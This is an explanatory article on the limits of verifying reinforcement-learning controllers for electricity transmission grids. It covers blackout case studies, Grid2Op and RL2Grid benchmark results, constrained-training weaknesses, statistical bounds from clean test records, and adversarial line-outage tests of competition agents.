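# Why reinforcement-learning controllers for electricity grids cannot be guaranteed to behave correctly in every operating state

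## Learned grid controllers and what a guarantee would have to cover

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts itself to score higher. Researchers have applied the method to many tasks on electricity grids. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) lists voltage regulation, frequency control, energy storage and demand response (getting customers to shift their consumption). RTE, the French transmission operator, opened another line of work in 2019 with a competition called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which trained programs keep a simulated grid running by switching equipment. Training produces a policy, which is a function that maps what the controller observes to an action. This function is now usually a neural network.

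Before an operator lets such a policy act on a real grid, someone has to take responsibility for what it will do. Tests provide some of the evidence, but loads and generation vary continuously, and equipment fails in combinations nobody has seen. The policy will eventually act in an operating state (the grid's loads, generation, voltages, line flows and connected equipment at one moment) that no test included. Whether anyone can guarantee beforehand that it will act correctly in that state depends on several choices, most of which have more to do with grids than with machine learning.

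### What grid operators control

A transmission grid carries power at high voltage from generators to the substations that feed towns and factories. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) explains to machine-learning readers the three constraints that grid operators must respect at all times.

Every line has a thermal limit because current heats the metal in proportion to the square of the current, and a hot line expands and sags until electricity may jump to the ground. Line loading is the flow on a line divided by its limit, so a line is overloaded when its loading is above 1. Voltage has to stay within about 10 per cent of its nominal value, or between 0.9 and 1.1 per unit (pu), where 1 pu is the nominal voltage. Generation also has to match consumption at every moment. When they match, frequency stays at 50 Hz in Europe and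 60 Hz in North America. It drops when generation runs short and rises when there is too much. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a deviation of roughly 2 Hz would probably bring down an entire grid.

These constraints operate on very different timescales. Protection equipment disconnects a faulty or overloaded element within milliseconds. *Reinforcement Learning for Selective Key Applications in Power Systems* (Chen, Qu and colleagues, 2022) describes frequency regulation as fast, energy scheduling as slow, and voltage control as involving both fast and slow devices. A line can usually bear an overload for a short while, and Grid2Op, RTE's simulator for switching problems, advances in five-minute steps. A person might therefore have time to check what a switching policy proposes, but there is no time to do this with a frequency controller.

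Once generation, consumption and the connections between them are given, the laws of circuits determine the flow on every line, so operators cannot send power down a line of their choosing. Engineers call the calculation of these flows and voltages a power flow. The exact version for alternating current is nonlinear. A linear approximation, the "DC" power flow, is faster to solve but leaves out voltage limits and reactive power (the part of an alternating flow that supports voltage and delivers no energy).

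Operators change the flows by changing the inputs. The cheapest way is to alter the topology, the pattern of connections between lines, generators and loads. Operators can switch a line in or out, or split a substation. A substation's lines, generators and loads attach to shared conductors called busbars, and moving some of them to a second busbar turns one node of the network into two. Operators can also redispatch, instructing some generators to produce more and others less, but this is more expensive. They disconnect customers only as a last resort.

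Topology changes cost little, but operators underuse them because good ones are hard to find. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) points out that the full optimisation problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. Operators mostly rely on experience, which becomes a poorer guide as wind and solar power make flows harder to predict. A learned policy might help them find good changes.

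### How one action becomes a blackout

In a hypothetical grid, three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 240 MW from a power station to a city, 80 MW apiece. If lightning disables one line, the other two carry 120 MW each, a loading of 1.2. Unless that load is reduced in time, they disconnect too, and the city loses power. Engineers call such a chain of failures a cascade.

If the operator had limited the total to 200 MW, the two remaining lines would have carried 100 MW each and the city would have kept its supply. This precaution follows the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. It doesn't protect against two of the three lines failing together, because the last line would then have to carry 200 MW alone.

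A wrong switching action can start a cascade, just as lightning can. On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German operator E.ON Netz switched off a double high-voltage line so that a ship could travel down the river Ems. Power shifted to other lines, and within half an hour one of them, from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf, had passed the neighbouring operator's warning level. According to the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's transmission operators, the dispatchers hurriedly coupled two busbars at Landesbergen without a load-flow calculation. They expected this to reduce the current on the line by about 80 amperes, but later simulations showed that it had increased the current by 67 amperes. The line tripped immediately, others followed, the European grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost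 power.

Trained dispatchers made this mistake without any neural network involved. They took an ordinary topology action, and its effect was in the opposite direction to the one they expected. A policy that switches busbars has to get that direction right every time it acts.

N-1 security has not always been enough either. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that every coordination calculation on the morning of 28 April 2025 had found the Iberian system N-1 secure. The first generators tripped at 12:32, and the blackout was complete by 12:33:29. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, and generators that disconnected one after another as voltages rose. An N-1 check removes one component at a time, so it does not cover such a combination.

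### What training maximises

In reinforcement learning, the agent (the program under training) observes a state at each step, which for a switching task includes the topology, generation, loads and line flows. It then takes an action, such as splitting a substation. The simulator calculates the next state and returns a reward, a number that measures how well the step went. In *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built with several grid operators, the reward combines a bonus for every step the grid stays in operation, a term for spare capacity on the lines, and a penalty for redispatch and energy losses. Training happens in simulation because nobody would allow trial and error on a live grid. A scenario is one simulated stretch of operation, with its loads, generation and outages.

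Training then searches for the policy π with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a reward 500 steps ahead, or about 42 hours, counts for less than a hundredth of an immediate one. E is the average over the starting states and all the random events that follow, weighted by how often each occurs.

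Because J is an expected value, it can be high even if the policy fails in a particular rare state. Suppose that a certain outage at a certain load occurs in one scenario out of a million, and that the policy blacks out the grid whenever it does but handles every other scenario perfectly. If a perfect scenario earns a return of 1 and the blackout earns 0, the policy's J is 0.999999. Someone who ran 10,000 random scenarios would have about a 99 per cent chance of never encountering the failure. J also doesn't identify the state in which the policy fails.

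Many algorithms improve a policy by following the gradient of J, the direction in which small changes to the network's parameters raise the return. Chen and colleagues give a formula for this gradient that weights each state's contribution by the fraction of time steps the policy spends there, so a state that never comes up has weight zero. The network will still produce an action in that state, because the same parameters serve all states, and the action may be a good one, but training has not corrected it.

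A designer can respond by giving blackouts a much larger penalty in the reward. This helps with rare states that appear in training, but not with states that never appear. A designer can also add explicit constraints. Marchesini and colleagues note that most real grid limits apply at every instant, but their benchmark caps the expected total violation over a whole scenario because existing algorithms handle such caps more easily. The cap is zero for failures to supply demand and for splits of the grid into islands. In theory, a zero cap is equivalent to the instantaneous rule, because a total that is never negative can average zero only if violations have zero probability. But the algorithm has to estimate that average from the scenarios it has sampled.

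### The size of the input space

The scenarios may miss part of the input space, which is the set of all observations a policy could receive, whether or not they occurred in training or tests. A common test case is the 118-bus grid, a network with 118 substations. One *RL2Grid* version has 186 lines, 62 generators and 99 loads. The figures below cover only the possible patterns of lines out of service, assuming a computer needs a thousandth of a second to check each pattern.

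| Lines out of service | Number of patterns | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 186 | 0.2 seconds |
| Exactly two | 17,205 | 17 seconds |
| Exactly three | 1,055,240 | 18 minutes |
| Any number | about 10^56 | about 3 × 10^45 years |

The figure in the last row is 2^186, because each of the 186 lines is either on or off. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives the same figure, 9.81 × 10^55, for the possible line actions on this grid, and 3.88 × 10^76 for its possible topologies.

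Substations add their own combinations. For a substation with two busbars, *RL2Grid* gives the number of possible rearrangements as

N = 2^(L + G + D − 1) − 2^(G + D) − 1

where L, G and D are the numbers of lines, generators and loads attached to it. Each element can sit on either busbar, which gives 2^(L + G + D) arrangements; swapping the two busbars changes nothing electrically, which halves the number. The subtraction mostly removes arrangements with every line on the same busbar, where any generator or load on the other one would be cut off. One substation in the small 14-bus test grid has four lines, two generators and one load, so N = 64 − 8 − 1 = 55. Every further element roughly doubles the count, and single substations in the larger grids have more than 65,000 configurations.

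None of this includes load or generation values, which are continuous. Even if each of the 99 loads could take only ten levels, there would be 10^99 combinations of load for every pattern of lines. A thousand years of simulated operation in five-minute steps contains only about 105 million states.

The largest of these numbers make the problem look somewhat harder than it is. In most of the 10^56 line patterns, the grid has already split into disconnected parts and no controller could be expected to save it, and many combinations of loads would never occur. Judging by the table, single outages take little computation to check for one fixed set of loads, and triple outages are still feasible. Exhaustive testing is infeasible because of the continuous quantities.

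A large input space does not rule out a guarantee, because a proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. For example, we can prove that the square of a real number is never negative without testing every number. If a policy and a grid have enough mathematical structure, a proof about whole regions of the input space can replace the tests. But a trained neural network has little structure of that kind, so a proof has to work with the network's actual parameters, and the computation required grows with the size of the network and of the region.

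### The form of a guarantee

The statement an operator would like to have can be written as follows: for every state in a set X, the resulting behaviour lies in a safe set F. With the details filled in:

for every s₀ in X, the states s₁, s₂, …, s_T all lie in F, where s_(t+1) = M(s_t, π(s_t))

M is a model of the grid that computes the next state from a state and an action, and T is the number of steps for which the guarantee must hold. X has to specify which load changes and lightning strikes during those steps the guarantee covers. A guarantee means little until someone has chosen X, F, T and M.

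The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) already puts the N-1 criterion in this form. It requires a grid in its normal state to remain within its security limits after any contingency from a defined list, once operators have taken remedial actions. The list corresponds to X and the limits to F. However, operators check the criterion only for the grid's current state or its forecast state for the next day, and repeat the check when conditions change. Each check takes a few hundred simulations on a grid the size of the 118-bus case. A guarantee about a policy, given before anyone switches it on, has to cover every grid state the policy may encounter.

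The regulation's definitions, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, offer a starting point for choosing X. An ordinary contingency is the loss of a single branch or injection, such as a line or a generator. An exceptional contingency consists of simultaneous losses with a common cause, and an out-of-range contingency includes simultaneous losses without a common cause. Whoever defines X for a learned policy has to decide which of these contingencies to include, and over which range of loads and generation. Measurements can also be wrong or missing, so the policy may receive an observation that matches no real state of the grid. An X containing only real operating states would exclude such observations.

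**Choosing F.** Many guarantees sound broader than they are because F is narrow. In the competitions that RTE started, the simulator controls voltage and balances generation and load, so an agent's results there show only how well it limits line overloads and keeps the grid connected. F should also account for how long an overload lasts. *RL2Grid* disconnects a line only after it has stayed overloaded for more than two steps, and European rules permit some temporary overloads. Forbidding every overload would make F simpler to define, but it would rule out policies that an operator would accept.

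**Choosing T.** A guarantee for a single action covers only whether the next state is safe. Each action also changes the state in which the policy must act next, so an action that is safe for five minutes may leave the grid with no good options an hour later. An *RL2Grid* scenario lasts a month, or about 8,600 steps, but a real grid runs indefinitely.

The model M can use linear or exact power-flow equations. It can represent the grid only in settled states or include the swings in voltage and frequency between them. Proofs generally get harder as the model becomes more faithful to the grid.

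### Impossible, too costly, or conditional

People who say that a learned controller "cannot be guaranteed" may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

A guarantee can be impossible because X contains a state from which no action leads to safety. For example, *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) reports, citing earlier work, that on its simulated grid the loss of line 93 inevitably sets off a cascade within three time steps. The agent's designers therefore left line 93 out of its N-1 check. If "inevitably" holds for every available action, then no controller, human or learned, can satisfy a guarantee that includes the loss of line 93 and lasts three steps. Better training would not help, but a stronger grid might, as might a safer operating point before the line fails. Excluding the loss of line 93 from X makes a guarantee possible again but does not make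 the line less likely to fail.

A guarantee can also be impractical because verification would take too long, even though an answer may exist. Verification means proving mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set, or finding an input that breaks it. This is a weaker claim than impossibility, and it may not stay true, because it depends on the method and the computer. A better algorithm, a smaller network or a narrower set of inputs can make verification feasible.

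A guarantee proved for a model applies to the grid only as far as the model matches the grid. The 2006 blackout shows that even a small mismatch can matter. The relay at the E.ON Netz end of the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line was set to trip at 3,000 amperes, while the one at the neighbour's end was set to trip at 2,100. E.ON Netz said its dispatchers were not aware of the lower setting. Even a correct proof that the current would stay below 3,000 amperes would not have kept the line from tripping.

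## Topology agents tested on simulated grids

Researchers who train policies to switch lines and busbars mostly test them in Grid2Op, the simulator used in RTE's competitions. They run each policy through a set of scenarios and record how long the grid stays in operation.

### The rules of the simulation

At each five-minute step, the agent receives a list of numbers giving the output of every generator, the demand at every load, the loading of every line, the busbar to which each element connects, and the waiting time before a line or substation can be switched again. This list has 4,295 entries on the 118-bus grid of the 2022 competition. By default, the agent may then rearrange one substation and switch one line, or do nothing. Some competitions also allow redispatch, cuts to wind and solar output, and the use of batteries.

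A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, and the agent cannot reconnect it for ten steps (50 minutes). The scenario ends early, in a "game over", as soon as the network splits or a load or generator becomes isolated. An agent can therefore complete a scenario even if some lines were briefly overloaded.

The competitions score each scenario from −100 to 100. According to van der Sar and colleagues, an agent scores −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching an agent that never acts, and 80 for finishing the scenario safely. The last 20 points are for reducing energy losses. An average can hide a blackout, since an agent that scores 80 in nine scenarios and −100 in a tenth still averages 62.

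RTE made the task harder after the first competition in 2019, which used a grid with 14 substations. In 2020 the grid grew to 36 substations with about 65,000 switching actions, and later that year to 118 substations. One 2020 track also added an opponent that disconnects lines during the scenario. The 2021 edition let agents raise an alarm for a human operator. The 2022 edition, which the organisers repeated in 2023, used the 118-substation grid with an energy mix meant for 2050, in which fossil fuels supply less than 3 per cent.

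Agents that relied on learning alone rarely won grid-control competitions. In the survey by van der Sar and colleagues, only one winner from 2019 chose its actions without first simulating candidates. In 2022 the agents in second and third place used no learning. The second-placed team had tried reinforcement learning but could not beat its own brute-force search with it.

### Survival rates on small and large grids

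Competition entries are hard to compare because each team chose its own inputs and actions, and the data changed from year to year. Marchesini and colleagues built *RL2Grid* to standardize these choices. Its seven base grids have 14, 36 or 118 substations, and some include planned maintenance, random line outages or batteries. The team used these grids to make 39 tasks, 32 for switching and 7 for redispatch. The switching tasks offer between 50 and about 73,000 actions. To select the smaller sets, the team simulated randomly chosen actions for 72 hours and kept those that let the grid survive longest.

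They then trained several standard algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. They also tested adding two rules based on what human operators do. Under the idle rule, the agent does nothing while every line is below 95 per cent of its limit. Under the recovery rule, the agent uses these periods to return the grid to its original topology, one substation at a time. The table shows the share of a month that the grid survived, on average, under PPO with 50 available actions.

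| Grid | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and random outages | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, random outages and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

A value of 0.28 means the grid lasted a little over eight days on average. No other algorithm in the comparison exceeded 0.29 on the larger grids, and the best result for redispatch on any grid was 0.25. These results are baselines, not the best achievable. Marchesini and colleagues stopped training after 48 hours, which particularly held back the versions with rules because they need more computation per step.

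The rules help by taking most decisions away from the neural network, which acts only when some line is close to its limit. A guarantee about the network would therefore have to cover fewer states, but those are the states in which a wrong action does the most damage.

### Why a cap on average cost does not bind in each state

*RL2Grid* also has 64 constrained tasks, two for each switching task. One version caps lost demand and islanding at zero, as described earlier. The other sets a cap above zero on the total number of overloaded lines and lines the simulator has disconnected because of overloads, counted at each step.

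Both versions are forms of a constrained Markov decision process, the usual framework for adding safety limits to reinforcement learning. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define its constraint as

J_c(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

where c₀, c₁, … are the costs at successive steps and d is the cap. The rest of the notation is the same as for the return J.

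Suppose the cap is 10 and, for simplicity, γ = 1. A policy that causes no overloads in 99 scenarios but incurs a cost of 1,000 in the hundredth has an average cost of 10, so it satisfies the constraint despite failing badly in one scenario.

The same expected cost can be written, up to a constant factor, as a sum over states and actions:

J_c(π) ∝ Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a)

Here x(s, a) is how often the policy reaches state s and takes action a there, with later visits counting for less. The constraint is a single inequality on this weighted sum, so it sets no limit for any particular state. Rare states have as little weight in the sum as they do in J.

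A per-step limit would instead require c(s_t, a_t) ≤ d for every t, with probability one. Kushwaha and colleagues note that engineers often enforce such a limit with a safety filter outside the learned policy. Even a limit that holds with probability one depends on the distribution of scenarios, because it doesn't cover states to which the simulator gives probability zero.

The usual training method has the same weakness. It subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, where λ is a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts as it goes:

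λ ← λ + α(J_c − d), with λ never below zero

α sets the size of the adjustment to λ. When the average cost in the sampled scenarios is above the cap, λ rises and training penalizes violations more heavily. When the average is below the cap, λ falls, and if it reaches zero, the cost no longer affects training. A dangerous state that is absent from the samples has no effect on λ.

Marchesini and colleagues tried this method with PPO on the 14-substation grid. The agent controlled the grid poorly and still often exceeded the caps. Its overloads were worse than those of agents without constraints, which the team attributes to the general difficulty of learning the constrained task. Because the test covered only one algorithm on one grid, it is weak evidence about constrained training in general.

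### How three agents failed

Survival rates do not show why a grid failed. For *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization* (2024), Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues collected failures of three agents on the 118-bus grid from the 2022 competition. The first agent never acts. The second, called Senior, combines a learned policy with fixed rules and acts when a line reaches 95 per cent of its limit. The third, TopoAgent, extends Senior by looking for a better overall topology once a line passes 85 per cent.

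The researchers ran each agent on 1,662 week-long scenarios, ten times each with different random seeds, for a total of 16,620 runs per agent. They compared the grid one step before each failure with the grid at the start of that scenario. A clustering algorithm then sorted the 39,635 failures into five groups of similar cases.

| | Does nothing | Senior | TopoAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 16,474 | 11,695 | 11,466 |
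| Share of all runs | 99% | 70% | 69% |
| *Share of failures in each group:* | | | |
| Changed topology | 10% | 61% | 58% |
| Disconnected lines | 56% | 12% | 12% |
| Lower demand | 26% | 19% | 22% |
| Higher line flows | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Higher generation | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Failures in the disconnected-lines group fell from 9,225 with the agent that does nothing to about 1,400 each with Senior and TopoAgent. But failures in the changed-topology group rose from 1,573 to 7,191 with Senior and 6,676 with TopoAgent. When grids in that group failed, on average five or six substations were no longer in their starting arrangement.

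The clusters group failures by what the grid looked like, not by cause, so they cannot show whether the agents' own switching led to the collapses. A tenth of the do-nothing agent's failures fall into the changed-topology group, although this agent never rearranges a substation. Failures in that group also came latest, after a median of 496 steps, or about 41 hours, and an active agent that survives longer has had more time to change the topology.

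Some of the failures were unavoidable. In 4,057 cases, about a tenth of the total, the opponent had disconnected the line between substations 21 and 22. The remaining lines in that area then overloaded, and a cascade followed in fewer than three steps. The agents could not reduce demand there, so no switching policy could have prevented these failures. Lehna and colleagues call this a design error and suggest that future versions of Grid2Op may need to let agents disconnect customers.

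The team also trained five models to predict failures by sorting grid states into four classes: survival, or failure in one, three or five steps. The best model, which combines many small decision trees, chose the right class in 82 per cent of cases. It correctly predicted whether the grid would survive or fail in 87 per cent of cases.

RTE also gave the researchers its separate validation environment for the 2022 competition, from which they took another 6,036 grid states. The model again predicted survival or failure with 87 per cent accuracy. Its balanced accuracy, which gives the four classes equal weight, was 76 per cent in both tests. The model was therefore about as accurate on new scenarios from the same competition, but the test did not include a different grid.

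An operator would probably find the warnings less useful than the 87 per cent figure suggests. Half of the states in the original data came before a failure, a far higher share than on a working grid. If one stressed state in a hundred led to a failure, and the model was right 87 per cent of the time about both kinds of state, it would raise about 15 false alarms for every correct one. Its predictions were also less certain when failure was further away. For states 25 minutes before a failure, it gave survival an average probability of 38 per cent. Lehna and colleagues point out that an attack on a line can destabilise a healthy-looking grid within a few steps.

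### Recent agents and unseen conditions

The agents in that study are now more than two years old. In *Learning to Run Power Networks* (August 2026), Zetto, Schäfer and Huang reported much better results on the 14-bus grid. Their agent uses methods from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. When a line reaches 98 per cent of its limit, the agent simulates up to 250 continuations and looks for the sequence of actions that keeps the grid running longest.

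The researchers had 1,004 scenarios of 28 days each and held back a tenth of them for testing. Their best version survived an average of 7,937 of 8,064 steps, or 98.43 per cent. A carefully tuned PPO agent survived 91.8 per cent, and an agent that did nothing survived 10.5 per cent. The figures for the two learned agents are averages of the best performance in each of four training runs, so both agents look somewhat better than they would in a typical run.

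The 98.43 per cent is a share of steps, not of completed scenarios. Zetto and colleagues also report a standard deviation of 515 steps. Both figures would be roughly what they reported if 6 per cent of the scenarios had failed, each about 2,200 steps before the end. That would be one blackout in about 17 four-week periods. Other patterns are possible, but the average means that at least 1.6 per cent of the scenarios ended early. The researchers describe the benchmark as effectively solved, which is fair for a research task, but a transmission operator could not accept a blackout every year or two. They also conclude that "pure reinforcement learning is not sufficient", since their agent depends on simulation and on fixed rules for reconnecting lines and restoring the original topology.

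Larger grids remain much harder. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, trained a second network to predict how heavily each action would load the grid, and let the policy choose only among the actions with the lowest predicted load. They tested the agent on five unseen weeks per grid. It kept the 14-bus grid running for all 2,017 steps and the 36-bus grid for 1,774 on average. On the 118-bus grid, where an opponent could disconnect up to three lines at once, it lasted 435 steps, or about a day and a half, compared with 113 for PPO and 718 for a switching-only version of a competition-winning agent.

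All these agents faced new scenarios from the same source as their training data. Distribution shift is a different problem, in which conditions in use differ from those in training. Van der Sar and colleagues measured its effect on a PPO agent trained on the 14-bus grid without unexpected outages. The agent completed 78.6 per cent of its test scenarios when no such outages occurred. When an opponent disconnected lines, it completed none and survived less than 5 per cent of the steps. Training with the opponent raised the share of steps survived only to 5.7 per cent.

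Lack of experience with outages cannot explain the whole drop, because a program that does not learn also went from completing all scenarios to completing none. That program simulates every available action and picks the best one for the next step. Some of these scenarios may have been impossible to complete. Van der Sar and colleagues suspect that the opponent's settings were too harsh, and cite other work in which the grid became almost inoperable once certain lines were out.

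*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that no earlier work had investigated whether policies cope with grid topologies outside their training data. The study uses graph neural networks, which take the pattern of connections as part of their input. Such a network can in principle process a grid with a missing line without being redesigned, but its output may still be wrong.

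Two other studies from 2025 tested this with neural networks that learn from solved examples instead of by trial and error. One, *Transferable Graph Learning for Transmission Congestion Management via Busbar Splitting* (2025), trained networks to choose which substations to split, using examples with every line in service. On the 14-bus grid, the networks became less accurate when a single line was missing. Accuracy fell less on larger grids, where one line matters less and training includes more varied local connections. Training on a mixture of intact grids, single outages and double outages also improved results.

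*Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Its network predicts the cheapest generator settings that respect the grid's limits, and it was accurate for most single outages without having trained on them. Training on a small set of the most serious outages made it robust to the rest. This is good evidence that a network can work on topologies it has not seen. But a guarantee would also have to cover the minority of outages for which the network was not accurate without that training.

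Small errors can add up when a policy acts repeatedly. Several competition agents begin by imitating an expert program. Van der Sar and colleagues explain that a slight departure from the expert's action can lead to a state the expert never visited. The agent has no example to follow there, so it is more likely to make another mistake and move further from familiar states. Its actions can therefore cause a distribution shift even if the weather, demand and equipment are the same as in training.

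### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that a future agent passes every test. Let p be the probability that it fails in a random scenario. If the scenarios are independent, the probability of no failures in n of them is

(1 − p)^n

The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. If the true failure rate were any higher, a clean record would have less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

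p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is good once n is more than a few dozen. For week-long scenarios, the exact formula gives the following bounds.

| Weeks without a failure | Upper bound on failures per week | Equivalent to one failure every |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 2 weeks |
| 100 | 3.0% | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 6 years |
| 15,600 | 0.019% | 100 years |

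The first row applies to Dogoulis and Cordy's perfect result on the 14-bus grid. An agent that blacks out the grid every other week on average could still get through five weeks without a failure. Showing that failures occur less than once in 100 years (5,200 weeks) would take about 3 × 5,200 = 15,600 clean weeks, or 300 simulated years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to nearly 25,000 weeks.

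Simulating 15,600 weeks is feasible. They contain about 31 million steps, fewer than the roughly 40 million on which Zetto and colleagues trained their agent. Dogoulis and Cordy found that the competition-winning agent took 81 milliseconds to decide each step on the 118-bus grid. At that speed, one computer would need about a month to compute the agent's decisions, and many computers could share the work. Satisfying the assumptions behind the formula is harder.

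Lehna and colleagues ran each agent 16,620 times, but on only 1,662 different scenarios, so the ten runs that shared the same underlying data were not ten independent tests. If an agent had passed every run, the right sample size, n, would have been between 1,662 and 16,620.

The bound applies to a single trained network with a fixed policy. If engineers find a failure, retrain the agent and run the same scenarios again, the retraining has in effect fitted the agent to those scenarios. They need fresh scenarios and must restart the count of scenarios from zero.

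The bound holds only for scenarios drawn from the same distribution as the test scenarios. Suppose an agent fails whenever two particular lines are out of service together, and the simulator produces this combination once in 100,000 weeks. The agent would probably pass a test of 15,600 weeks. If ageing equipment made the combination occur once in 100 weeks on the real grid, the agent would fail there about every two years.

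Marchesini and colleagues list several ways in which their simulated grids differ from real ones. The data are synthetic, real networks may have thousands of buses, and real operators, unlike the agents, cannot connect every element to every busbar. The simulation also omits some dangers, since Grid2Op's five-minute steps and automatic voltage control mean it could not reproduce a collapse like the Iberian one of 2025, however long the test ran.

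Even when every assumption holds, the bound applies to the failure rate, not to individual states. Testing randomly drawn scenarios can show that the failing states in X, the set of starting states that a guarantee must cover, have a small total probability, but not that there are none.

### The case for testing in simulation

Simulation is still the obvious place to start. A simulated blackout harms nobody, so researchers can cause 39,635 of them to learn how agents fail. They can also repeat a scenario with the same loads and outages and change only the agent. Otherwise, it would be hard to know that the idle rule raised PPO's survival on the 14-substation grid from 0.74 to 0.99, because differences in weather could also explain the increase.

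Testing also places no restrictions on the agent. It works for a neural network of any size and for agents that combine a neural network with search and hand-written rules, as most of the successful competition entries do. Tests can run the agent in closed loop for long periods, so they can reveal an action that looks harmless at first but leaves the grid in trouble hours later.

Most importantly, tests find real faults. They exposed the line whose loss no agent could survive, the constrained agents that overloaded lines more than unconstrained ones did, and the agents that did well until a line went out. One failure disproves the claim that a policy is safe in every state, as long as the simulator is right about that failure. Tests find such cases faster when outages are not chosen at random, so Marchesini and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks replace random outages with a check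 of every single-component failure, an adversary designed to defeat the particular agent, or both.

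## Competition-winning agents under deliberately chosen line outages

In 2021, Pan and colleagues tested agents from RTE's 2020 competitions against an adversary trained to defeat them. They froze an agent's policy and used reinforcement learning to train the adversary, which could disconnect lines. The adversary's reward was the negative of the agent's, so causing an early blackout gave it the highest reward.

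### Random and learned opponents

*Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, by the RTE researchers Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), describes an opponent already used in one of the 2020 competitions. Once a day, at a random moment, it disconnected one line for four hours. It selected the line at random from a list of ten, favouring lines that were more heavily loaded than usual. The organisers wanted attacks that were dangerous but also hard to predict and spread evenly over the ten lines. They did not try training an opponent, because that would have required reliable and varied agents to train it against.

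Pan and colleagues used the 14-bus grid and a larger one that they label "118-bus". The larger grid is only part of the 118-bus network and has 36 substations and 59 lines. On each grid they ran ten test scenarios of up to 864 five-minute steps, or three days. The adversary could attack only about a sixth of the lines, and only once every 50 steps, or about four hours. The researchers did not let it attack lines whose disconnection caused an immediate blackout.

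They tested the KAIST agent, which had won a competition without an opponent, and the PARL agent, which had won the one with RTE's random opponent. For comparison, they ran two opponents that do not learn. One picks any line on the list with equal probability, and the other favours lines with high flows. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 864, before a blackout.

| Opponent | KAIST agent, 14-bus | KAIST agent, "118-bus" | PARL agent, "118-bus" |
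|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Random | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Random, favouring high flows | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| Learned adversary | 160 | 35 | 7 |

The learned adversary cut survival by 95 per cent for the KAIST agent on the larger grid and by 99 per cent for the PARL agent. On the 14-bus grid, it cut survival by 80 per cent. In most runs, a single disconnection was enough to cause the blackout.

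Random outages alone caused most of the KAIST agent's collapse on the larger grid, cutting its survival from 738 steps to 55, or from two and a half days to under five hours. The learned adversary cut it to 35 steps, which is not much lower given standard errors of 8 and 6 steps. The PARL agent is better evidence that learned attacks do more damage than random ones, since it lasted almost nine hours under random outages but only 35 minutes under chosen ones. Both figures come from harsher conditions than the competition's, because Pan and colleagues allowed nearly six attacks a day instead of one.

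An attacker might not have access to the agent it wants to defeat, so Pan and colleagues trained adversaries against one agent and used them on others. The adversary trained on the KAIST agent cut the survival of a third competition agent, NANYANG, from 451 steps to 98. It had apparently learned which lines were critical to the grid, as well as how the KAIST agent behaved. Keeping an agent's code secret would therefore offer limited protection.

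### Searching for failures and proving their absence

A learned adversary can find failures that random tests miss because it uses the results of earlier attempts. Suppose an agent fails only if it loses one particular line out of ten during one particular hour of the day. A random outage has a 1 in 240 chance of causing this failure. If the failure requires two such outages in a row, each with its own line and hour, the chance is 1 in 57,600. An adversary that learns that the first outage weakens the grid will repeat it, and then has to find only the second.

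The same example shows how a search can miss a failure. If the first outage causes no visible harm, the learner gets no feedback that favors repeating it and does little better than chance. The learner may also find one effective attack early and stop exploring. A search that finds nothing may therefore mean either that the agent is safe or that the search was too weak.

The difference from a proof can be written as an inequality. Let D(x) be the highest line loading that follows from x, a combination of loads and outages in the set X that a guarantee must cover. The true worst case, D*, is the largest value of D(x) anywhere in X. If a search tries x₁, …, x_k and a proof establishes that D(x) never exceeds U, then

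max D(x_i) ≤ D* ≤ U

The search gives a lower limit on the worst-case line loading, and the proof gives an upper limit, U. If the search finds a loading of 1.15, the agent can overload a line. If the proof gives U = 0.98, no line is overloaded in X. If the search has found nothing above 0.95 and the best available proof gives U = 1.4, it is still unknown whether the agent can overload a line in X. More searching might find a higher loading, but it cannot reduce U.

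The NANYANG agent survived for 186 steps against an adversary that Pan and colleagues trained directly against it, but for only 98 against the one they trained on the KAIST agent. Testing with only the first adversary would have made the agent seem nearly twice as durable, and a third adversary might have shortened its survival further.

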